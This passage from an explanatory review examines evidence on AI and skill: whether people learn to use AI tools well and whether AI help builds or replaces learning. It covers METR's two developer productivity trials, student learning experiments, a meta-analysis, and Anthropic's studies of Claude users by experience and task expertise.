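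Most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from how people practised, since someone who submits AI-written solutions will tend to solve more problems on the first try, need fewer attempts and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Ordinary users whose practice fitted this pattern more closely by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a shortfall of about 6% against the average gain of about 300.

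Yao found no clear shortfall among users who had also reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. For one of these, a contest for university teams, Yao also compared how far each finalist's practice had shifted towards the AI pattern. Among finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived, a larger shift was associated with the team solving slightly more problems, about 0.16 more on an average of 4.8. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds remove people who let AI do the practising for them, leaving those who practise with it.

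That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The change in practice style did not coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and people who began competing before either tool was released practised in much the same way at the same stage of their careers. The ratings come from online contests where people could have used AI. When Yao loosened the definition of an active user, a shortfall appeared among the finalists too.

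### When use teaches and when it replaces learning

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports how undergraduates used AI in the experiment where they learned more with it and kept part of the gain a week later. The 211 students spent up to 35 minutes studying a topic such as gene editing and writing an essay about it. The researchers read the chat logs of those who had used AI and found that about 61% had worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both.

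Students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays, 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, which would lift a middling student into roughly the top 7%. A week later, when they wrote unaided, their advantage was gone. Students who had asked for explanations gained almost nothing on the first essay but were 0.24 standard deviations ahead on the later test, enough to lift a middling student to about the 59th percentile. The 9% who asked for explanations were probably fewer than ten people. The researchers randomised access to AI but let students choose how to use it, so more diligent students may simply have asked for more explanations.

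Experiments that assign the kind of help people get largely remove that doubt. The same article lists six that steered learners towards explanations, hints or their own notes. Later test scores rose in four of them, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the maths experiment, a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss in exam marks. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment with a simulated assistant. People asked for more help when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), reducing how often people ask for answers may preserve what they learn, but getting them to outperform people who never had AI is harder.

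These results seem to contradict the outage test, in which the agents who copied most learned most. The difference may be that a support agent has to read the customer's problem and judge whether the suggestion fits, and then sees how the customer reacts. Similar problems soon come up again, since 16 topics make up over 90% of chats. The suggested question or phrase is also a large part of what the agent needs to learn. A student who copies a maths solution gets the answer without practising the method, and doesn't find out what is missing until the exam. No single experiment has tested this explanation, which rests on comparing very different kinds of work.

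The quality of the advice also matters, especially for beginners, who are least able to spot a bad suggestion. In customer support, the vendor had drawn on the best agents' chats, and the assistant made no suggestion when it had too few examples. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a university economics course where a tutor checked AI-generated study guides and podcasts before students saw them. Marks rose by 2.3 out of 50, and about three quarters of the gain came from the weakest fifth of students. The average gain depends on a few very low marks in the comparison year, but the rise in the share of students reaching the 60% grade boundary does not. Dang and Nguyen contrast this with Kenyan entrepreneurs who received open-ended advice from an AI mentor and had to decide for themselves what to act on. The stronger entrepreneurs did better and the weaker ones did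 worse.

Existing expertise can also determine whether the same use of AI helps people learn or replaces learning. The junior patent lawyers showed no average gain on the later unaided task, but Yao notes that they were more likely to score either well or poorly than juniors who had worked without AI. Some had apparently learned faster with the tool, while others had let it do the work they needed to practise.

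## Experienced programmers with and without AI: METR's two trials

In customer support, new agents gained the most from AI, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, ran two trials with much more experienced workers, programmers who had worked on the same software for years. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took longer when the programmers could use AI. In the second, which began that August, tasks probably took less time with AI, but by then many programmers were unwilling to work without it, and METR no longer trusted the measurement.

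### Sixteen developers and 246 of their own tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". Because the developers defined the tasks before this assignment, they could not appear more productive by splitting one job into two or writing longer code.

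When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time. When AI was disallowed, they could use search engines but no generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes that reviewers asked for.

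The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the average task took about two hours. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differ by more, 34%, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the equation

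log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI. The coefficients α, β and δ come from the data. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase means that β is about 0.17. Measuring time from the screen recordings instead of the developers' reports gave nearly the same answer on the tasks that had both (25% against 24%).

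The recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they already knew well. Long-standing contributors know things that nobody has written down, for example that an odd line of code must stay because old data depends on it, and the model did not have this information. One developer who was new to a tool thought AI had saved three hours on it. The result is therefore weak evidence about new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues think large gains are possible.

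### The gap between believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that the saving had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would be long, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times. This error probably contributed to the slowdown, because someone who is free to ignore a tool and can tell when it slows them down should never lose much time by having it. People who can't tell when AI slows them down also have little to go on when deciding where to use it, which makes it harder to learn to use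 it well.

Nobody has established why the gap exists, and Rush told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully answer the question. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of all the developers in the trial kept using Cursor afterwards. They may have accepted slower work because it was easier, which would explain why they continued but not why they misjudged the time.

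### Three tests for learning

If the developers were slower with AI because they were still learning to use it, the slowdown should shrink with practice. Becker and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

The researchers first split the developers by earlier experience with AI tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before the trial, and AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the others. Earlier use of GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool, or of chatbots made no clear difference either.

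To check whether developers improved during the trial, METR left out up to the first eight tasks each person did with AI. The slowdown stayed about the same. But the average developer did only 8.5 tasks with AI, so leaving out eight removes most of the data, and the result then depends on the few people who did many more.

The last test grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor, counting use before and during the trial. There was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours, tasks took about 25% less time with AI, but this group consisted of one developer. After the paper came out, a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours of Cursor use before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks to the group moves the estimated effect of AI to roughly zero.

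These tests are fair evidence that a few days of practice would not have removed the slowdown, and all the developers had received basic training in Cursor at the start. The tests can't show what months of practice would do, since 50 hours is little more than a working week. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output was still growing nine months after they first used AI, though some of that growth may have come from better models.

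### The repeat from August 2025

METR began a second trial, with newer tools and more people, to try to follow the effect of AI over time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
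| Projects | Large and mature | More varied, some small and new |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Change in time with AI (95% interval) | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%); new: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

The larger problem was missing data. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. According to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. Others didn't finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. The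 cut in pay probably made all this worse.

Such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 21.5% of the time. If the developer keeps the three tasks with the largest savings out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

METR therefore called the data an unreliable signal and thought the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates. It also had trouble measuring time, because developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The finished work sometimes differed between conditions, with more tests or documentation in one than in the other.

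TFD (2026) estimated how much the missing tasks could matter in an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The estimated speed-up was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the best cases in the data, TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20%. These assumptions deliberately favour a large effect, but the estimate could still be too low because it is based on tasks that developers were willing to do by hand. A task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI is far outside that range.

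### Practice, better models or lost skill

The results from the ten returning developers can't show how much of their apparent improvement with AI came from learning. The first trial found a 19% slowdown, and some months later the same people seemed to be 18% faster with AI. By then, at least four things had changed: the developers had more practice, the models were better, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become common, and the developers chose which tasks to submit under different pay.

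The comparison is also imperfect because the 19% is an average for all 16 original developers, and the six who did not return may have differed from the ten who did.

The developers may also have got worse at working without AI. The trials measure time with AI relative to time without it, so AI appears more useful if unaided work slows down. In an extreme case, a task could take 119 minutes with AI in both trials while the time without AI rose from 100 to 145 minutes. The result would then go from 19% slower to 18% faster with no improvement in using AI. Such a large loss of skill within months is implausible for people with years of experience, but a smaller one could explain part of the change. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility in the first paper.

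Comparing the returning developers with the newcomers doesn't solve the problem, although both groups had access to the same models. Some newcomers may have had as much practice with AI as the returning developers, and the newcomers worked on different projects, including smaller and newer ones. The newcomers' interval (−15% to +9%) also lies inside that of the returning developers, so the data can't establish that the groups differed.

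To separate the causes, researchers would have to control which model people use. METR did this in a pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). All participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and they were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

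Random assignment makes the two groups equally practised on average, so this difference comes from the model and from how people adapt to it within a day. The figure may not hold for ordinary programming, because it comes from a single pilot on one task where progress is easy to measure. The returning developers' results also left unclear how much was due to newer models and how much to practice, and this design measures only the effect of the model. Measuring the effect of practice would mean bringing the same people back after months of practice and giving them the old model again.

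Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models in November 2026 and found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Reading the transcripts

Since people increasingly refuse to work without AI, METR also looked for methods that don't require them to. One method used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. METR then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute stretch in which they typed at least one message. If someone was active for an hour on work that the model estimated at four hours, the time-saving factor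 would be four.

The time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, and METR regards these as upper limits on the real gain in productivity. It checked the language model's estimates against only 34 human estimates. The model was usually within a factor of two to three of them, and in most cases it overestimated the time without AI. Transcripts also leave out work that people do without an agent. A researcher who works four times as fast during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done over the day.

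Even with these errors, the spread between people is interesting, because seven colleagues used the same tool in the same month and the highest savings were nearly nine times the lowest. The person who saved the most kept an average of more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. People can learn to manage several agents without a new model, so part of the spread may reflect skill. But the seven also did different work, and someone who runs many agents may use the extra capacity for less important tasks. In METR's first trial, developers did each task either with or without AI, so the trial couldn't capture much of the gain from running several agents at once.

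### Why speed on a task and value of work differ

AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In a small check of transcripts, METR looked at eight pull requests by one staff member, who would not have done about half of that work without AI. Doing such tasks by hand would have taken many hours, but nobody would have spent those hours, so the time saved is a poor measure of how much more the person achieves.

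A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 30 hours on her main project, where AI makes her 1.2 times as fast, so she does 36 hours' worth of work. In the other ten hours she has an agent build charts and dashboards that would have taken 84 hours by hand. In total she has done 120 hours' worth of work, so she is three times as fast as before. But if the dashboards are only as useful to the project as 24 hours of her ordinary work, her week is worth 60 hours of that work, or 1.5 times what it was.

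METR (2026) found a gap of about this size when it surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and value between February and April 2026. They included software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, while three differently worded questions about the value of their work gave median gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

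There is reason to doubt the survey's figure of 1.3. That same spring, the developers in the first trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which corresponds to working 1.25 times as fast, but measurements showed that they were slower with it. The survey asked different people a somewhat different question, so its respondents may really have gained. But 1.3 is so close to 1.25 that they could easily have had the same mistaken impression.

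There are other reasons to think the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see finished work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made them more realistic, although it may have made them too cautious. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster.

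People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, perhaps because they had learned to use them well, though this could also be a selection effect. On average, respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months but coding agents for only seven, so many were still in the early stages of learning to use agents.

AI can also speed up an intermediate step more than it increases finished output. On GitHub, where developers publish code, those with AI tools write much more code, but the amount of software they release grows much less, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

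### A pooled estimate that did not rise

If better models or growing experience were steadily making programmers more productive, later studies should find larger effects than earlier ones. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies, published between 2022 and 2025, that compared programming with and without AI. It converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals, which put studies of task time and studies of code output on the same scale.

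The pooled effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58, which would lift an average programmer to about the 63rd percentile. When Maier and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of publication, the estimate settled near this value and did not rise as newer models came out. They suggest that the main influence on productivity may be something other than the power of the models or people's skill with AI.

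The flat line is weak evidence for that conclusion. Each point averages a new study with all the earlier ones, which hides recent changes. Suppose the first 12 estimates averaged 0.33 and the last four averaged 0.66. If all 16 counted equally, the pooled estimate would rise only to 0.41, well within the interval, even though the effect of AI had doubled. The studies are also ordered by publication date, and a paper from 2025 may describe a tool from two years earlier. Six of the 14 studies tested GitHub Copilot.

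Changes in how researchers study AI could hide progress too. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory result differed clearly from zero. If researchers moved over time from short exercises to real projects, the measured effects would tend to shrink even as the tools improved. The line also can't show whether individuals learn, because each study used different people. A person could double their output over a year of practice while the average across studies of mostly new users stayed the same.

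The paper has much stronger evidence that the setting matters. The type of setting (laboratory, company or open-source project) accounted for about 36% of the variation between results. The small effect in open-source projects fits METR's results with developers who know their code well. Studies with a lower risk of bias also tended to find smaller effects (0.08, against 0.50 for the rest), but there were so few studies that this difference could be due to chance.

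Maier and colleagues separately pooled ten studies of people learning to program. Students taught with AI did much better than other students in exams that allowed it (0.76) but no better in exams that didn't (−0.06). This matches the experiments in which a chatbot raised students' practice marks but not their unaided exam results.

The search for studies ended on 5 December 2025, before METR published the results of its second trial and before most research on coding agents appeared. The pooled estimate therefore mainly reflects autocomplete and chatbots and would be a poor guide to what programmers gain from agents in late 2026.

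## Claude users by length of experience and knowledge of the task

The companies that sell AI models are well placed to study whether people improve with practice, because they know when each customer signed up and can classify what happened in each conversation. The success gap mentioned earlier, between people who had signed up for Claude at least six months before and newer users, comes from a report Anthropic published in March 2026. Three months later, its study of Claude Code found a larger gap between people who knew the subject of their task and people who didn't. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that practice with its product helps, though it also publishes the main objections to its findings.

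### What people use Claude for, and where

The March report covers one million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. They come from Claude.ai, the chat service, and from the API, which developers use to build Claude into other software and which Claude Code runs on. Claude matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation.

Programming and related work made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, more than any other kind of work, but use became more varied between November 2025 and February 2026. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in many countries were on holiday. Some coding had moved from the chat service to Claude Code. The average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai, a rough measure of the tasks'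 value, fell from $49.30 an hour in Anthropic's first report to $47.90.

The United States, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea used Claude.ai most in total, according to an earlier Anthropic report. The top 20 countries accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February, up from 45% three months earlier. Within the United States, the top five states' share of use per person fell from 30% to 24% in six months. At that pace, use per person would be roughly equal across states in five to nine years.

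These shifts make it harder to compare newer and longer-term users, because people who signed up recently differ as a group from those who signed up earlier. The sampling period also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic says brought in many first-time users.

### Five points, three points and four points

Longer-term users succeeded in 73.1% of their conversations and newer users in 66.7%, according to figures reproduced by PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising. Anthropic describes longer-term users as having a 10% higher success rate, which is the relative difference, rounded up from 9.6%. The absolute difference is 6.4 percentage points.

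Anthropic then used regressions to find out how much of the gap remained after allowing for other differences. The simplest version is

success = a + b × longterm,

where success is 1 if the conversation succeeded and 0 if it failed, and longterm is 1 if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. With only one explanatory variable, b is simply the difference between the two groups' success rates. It came out at about 5 points, slightly below the 6.4 in the published averages and equal to about 7.5% of the newer users' rate.

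That gap could arise without any difference in skill. Suppose Claude succeeds at 90% of translations and 50% of financial models, whoever asks. If translations make up 60% of longer-term users' requests and 50% of newer users', the success rates are 74% and 70%. To remove this effect, Anthropic gave each task its own starting level in the regression (a fixed effect), so that b reflected only differences between people doing the same task. It did this for both the O*NET categories and narrower groups of similar requests, such as analysing and valuing specific companies. The gap fell to about 3 points.

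The last version added fixed effects for the model people used, their country, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal reasons.

| What the regression holds constant | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 points |
| The task | About 3 points |
| The task, model, purpose and country | About 4 points |

The rise from 3 to 4 implies that, within the same task, longer-term users were somewhat more often in situations where conversations tend to fail, so the earlier comparison slightly understated their advantage.

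Adding controls doesn't necessarily bring the estimate closer to the effect of learning, because some of the things held constant are themselves skills. Someone who has learned what Claude does well and poorly will bring it more of what it does well, and the task controls remove that gain. The same applies to choosing a model. People with paid accounts used Opus, at the time Anthropic's most capable and expensive class of model, for 55% of programming tasks and 45% of educational ones. Across occupations, every extra $10 in the hourly wage for a task was associated with a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the share of conversations using Opus, and 2.8 points among developers using the API. If people learn through use to match the model to the task, the regression with full controls leaves out that gain.

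### What longer-term users do differently

Longer-term users were 8.7 points less likely to give Claude a complete task in a single instruction, such as "write this email". They were 3.6 points more likely to work through several versions of a result and 3.4 points more likely to use Claude to learn about something. These results count against Anthropic's earlier suspicion that experienced people would automate more.

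But how people work with Claude may depend as much on the product as on the person. In *Cadences*, a later report in the same series, Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. If longer-term users had moved the work they delegate into Claude Code, their remaining chats would look more collaborative without any change in their habits.

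The share of conversations that were for work was 7 percentage points higher among more experienced users than among newer ones. Experienced users' prompts took an estimated 12.3 years of schooling to understand, compared with 11.5 for newer users' prompts. Personal use accounted for 38% of conversations among people who had signed up a year earlier and 44% among the newest users. AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups were among the tasks whose users had used Claude longest. Writing haikus, checking sports scores and planning party food attracted the newest users.

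### Learning, early adopters or survivors

The remaining gap could still be a selection effect, because Anthropic's controls compare people doing the same task, and those people can still differ in ability. Differences between countries suggest how strong that effect might be. In some poorer countries, where few people use Claude, the average use is more complex than in richer ones because most users are still technical early adopters. Practice is unlikely to explain this difference between countries.

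People who get little from Claude are also more likely to stop using it. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations while the other half succeed in 60%. The average is 70%. Over the next six months, half of the weaker group leaves. The 50 stronger users and 25 weaker ones who remain have an average of

(50 × 80% + 25 × 60%) / 75 = 73.3%,

although nobody has learned anything. A fresh intake of the same kind would still average 70%, so the comparison would show a gap of 3.3 points, between the 3 and 4 points that Anthropic found with controls. To produce a gap of 5 points, two thirds of the weaker group would have to leave. Neither figure is implausible for a chat service that people can try for free.

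The same gap can appear even if nobody leaves. Anthropic sampled conversations, so a person who uses Claude twice as often counts twice as much. If all 100 people stay but the stronger half comes to use Claude twice as often as the weaker half, the average success rate is again 73.3%.

Anthropic reports similar results however it defines a long-term user, so the gap between long-term and newer users is unlikely to result from the choice of a six-month threshold. However, changing the threshold does not correct for people who stopped using Claude or for ability that users had from the start.

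Time since signing up is also a poor measure of experience with AI. Someone who switched to Claude in January after two years with ChatGPT counts as a new user, while someone who opened an account a year ago but did not use it until last week counts as experienced. Both errors would make the measured gap between the two groups smaller than the true effect of practice, so not every bias favours Anthropic's interpretation.

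### Claude as the judge of success

Claude judged which conversations had succeeded by answering specific questions about anonymised transcripts. Anthropic introduced this measure in January 2026. It doesn't show whether the user ever used the answer or later found a mistake in it.

The judge's errors would distort the gap if they differed between the two groups, but not if it were equally generous to everyone. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a study of a large public collection of chatbot conversations, suggests that they could differ. At least one sign of failure appeared in 64% of conversations by fluent users, a higher share than among novices. Novices tended to accept the AI's plans and answers passively, and often didn't get the information they needed. When a novice accepts a wrong answer and leaves, the transcript looks like a success, whereas a fluent user who spots the error and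 pushes back leaves evidence of a failure. Errors of this kind would make the true advantage of experienced users larger than the 5 points that Anthropic measured.

There may also be a bias in the other direction. Claude can more easily recognise that it has met a goal if the user stated the goal precisely, and a user who keeps revising until the result is right will usually end the conversation with a successful result. Asking a sample of users a week later whether they had used the result would show which bias is larger.

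### Following the same people over time

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) avoids much of the selection problem because it follows individual users instead of comparing different users. It finds that people changed their habits very little. Heavy users interacted with the AI differently from others even in their earliest conversations, and changes in average behaviour came mostly from new users who differed from earlier ones. Among users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot for its search engine, task completion rose by only 0% to 2% over time.

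This is the most direct evidence that practice doesn't explain Anthropic's gap, but it doesn't rule out learning. Users' messages became 6% to 10% more complex over the same period, so people may have improved while attempting harder tasks. They also moved from trying different uses to repeating the ones that worked. People probably have less reason to develop skill with a chatbot attached to a search engine than with a tool they depend on for their job.

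*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) follows a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start, and had tried twice as many of 53 kinds of task. The second figure can only rise, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried. Both figures measure use, which is easier to measure than skill, and neither shows whether the answers got better.

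Microsoft reports that it takes 11 weeks for most users of its office assistant, also called Copilot, to say that it has improved their productivity, enjoyment of work and work-life balance and lets them attend fewer meetings. The average user reported saving 14 minutes a day, and the most efficient users 30. Eleven weeks is longer than the one or two months in which the customer-support agents made most of their gains, but these are users' own impressions, from research by the company that sells the product. Their answers could also reflect habit rather than greater skill.

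*Cadences* links a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it in May and June 2026, but it doesn't repeat the comparison of success rates. Of those surveyed, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who mostly delegated tasks were about as likely to feel they learned more as people who worked through tasks with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode while people feel they are learning, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower. The survey excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which removes many of the people who got little out of Claude.

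One analysis in *Cadences* uses time since signing up as a proxy for enthusiasm, because it separates early from later adopters. The March report used the same variable as a proxy for experience. Time since signing up reflects both, so a single week of data can't distinguish them.

Anthropic could test whether practice raises success rates by using records from a longer period. It could measure how often everyone who signed up in, say, August 2025 succeeded in their first month, including those who later left. If the people still active in February had succeeded in 73% of conversations in their first month too, practice would have added nothing. If they had risen from 65% to 73%, some of the rise could still come from better models. The rise among newcomers could be used to roughly correct for this. If new users succeeded in 62% of conversations in August and 67% in February, about 5 of the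 8 points would probably be due to better models and the other 3 to practice.

Even this correction fails if the kind of people who join changes, as it probably did when the Super Bowl advertisements ran. An experiment would be more reliable. Anthropic could offer training or extra usage to a random half of new users, then compare the two halves six months later on the same tasks with the same model, including people who had stopped using Claude.

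### Firms with the same models

Use differs much more between firms than between newer and more experienced users. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user. In January 2026 the top tenth produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking, and by June 8.3 times as many. All the firms could buy the same models, so the gap must come from how they use them. At the heaviest-using firms, 19% of active users each week used "skills", reusable instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular job, compared with 3% at typical firms.

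That fits the idea that organisations learn, but OpenAI draws up a new ranking every month, so the top tenth in June may not be the same firms as in January. Agents also produce far more text than chatbots for the same request. By June, OpenAI's agent Codex accounted for 64% of business customers' output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined, so the gap widened partly because some firms had moved to agents. Using more tokens also doesn't guarantee better results.

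Chatterji and colleagues also studied firms six months after they adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. Early-career employees, who had the least experience of the job, used it the most, sending 13 more messages a week than executives.

### Knowledge of the task in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It covers sessions in which a person and the agent take turns, and excludes automated runs and use through other companies' software. About 56% of sessions were spent writing, fixing or testing code or running other agents. The rest were spent operating software, exploring or planning, and producing analyses or documents.

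Anthropic had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a test. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

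Claude also rated each person's expertise in the task, rather than their general ability, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely they framed instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct them. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python, but who specified exactly which rules a script must follow and noticed the case it got wrong, counted as an expert.

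Claude did more work per prompt for experts than for novices. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference comes from the kind of work experts do and the models they use. With those and several other factors held constant, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times without those controls.

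For its looser measure of success, Anthropic had Claude judge from the whole transcript whether the person had fully or partly got what they wanted. The stricter measure, "verified success", also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or explicit confirmation from the user. The table compares sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, by people in the same broad type of occupation.

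| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Failed with no code written after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

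Many useful sessions leave no hard evidence of success, so a verified success rate of 15% doesn't mean that novices failed in the other 85% of sessions. Most of the advantage of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to matter far more than mastery. The comparison of sessions that ran into trouble probably understates experts' ability to recover, because their troubled sessions had about twice the estimated value of novices', which suggests the problems were harder.

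The more serious problem is that the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript. Asking the agent to run tests makes a user look like an expert, and tests that pass count as evidence of success, so the two ratings are partly related by definition. A session that goes badly can also make someone look like a novice, because the agent is then more likely to correct them. Novices still did 14 or 15 points worse on the looser measure, which depends less on tests. Measuring people's knowledge before they began would remove the problem.

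### Why expertise is different from practice

The study doesn't measure how long people had used Claude Code. That is separate from how well they know the task, so a tax lawyer could be an expert in tax law on their first day of using it. People learn a subject through study and work, whether or not they use AI, but they learn what an agent can do by using it.

The rating may still partly reflect skill with the tool. People probably learn to give precise instructions and ask for checks over months of working with an agent, so a practised user might look more expert in every subject. Anthropic could separate subject knowledge from skill with the tool by adding time since first use to the regression.

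The result is also compatible with METR's first trial, in which programmers with years of experience on their own projects were slower with AI. METR compared the same people with and without AI, while the Claude Code study compares people who all use it. An expert can succeed more often than a novice with Claude and still gain less from it, because the expert would also have succeeded more often alone. In customer support, the most skilled agents gained least from the assistant for much the same reason.

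A background in programming mattered less than knowledge of the task. Claude inferred people's occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents they referred to, and could do so in about 70% of sessions. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software workers, and managers did slightly better than the software workers. Managers may be good at delegating, or they may be more likely to tell the agent that it has done what they asked, which counts as evidence of success.

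These other professionals were not a random sample of their occupations. A lawyer who uses a coding agent to write a script is unusual among lawyers, so the figures are weak evidence of what would happen if every lawyer tried it.

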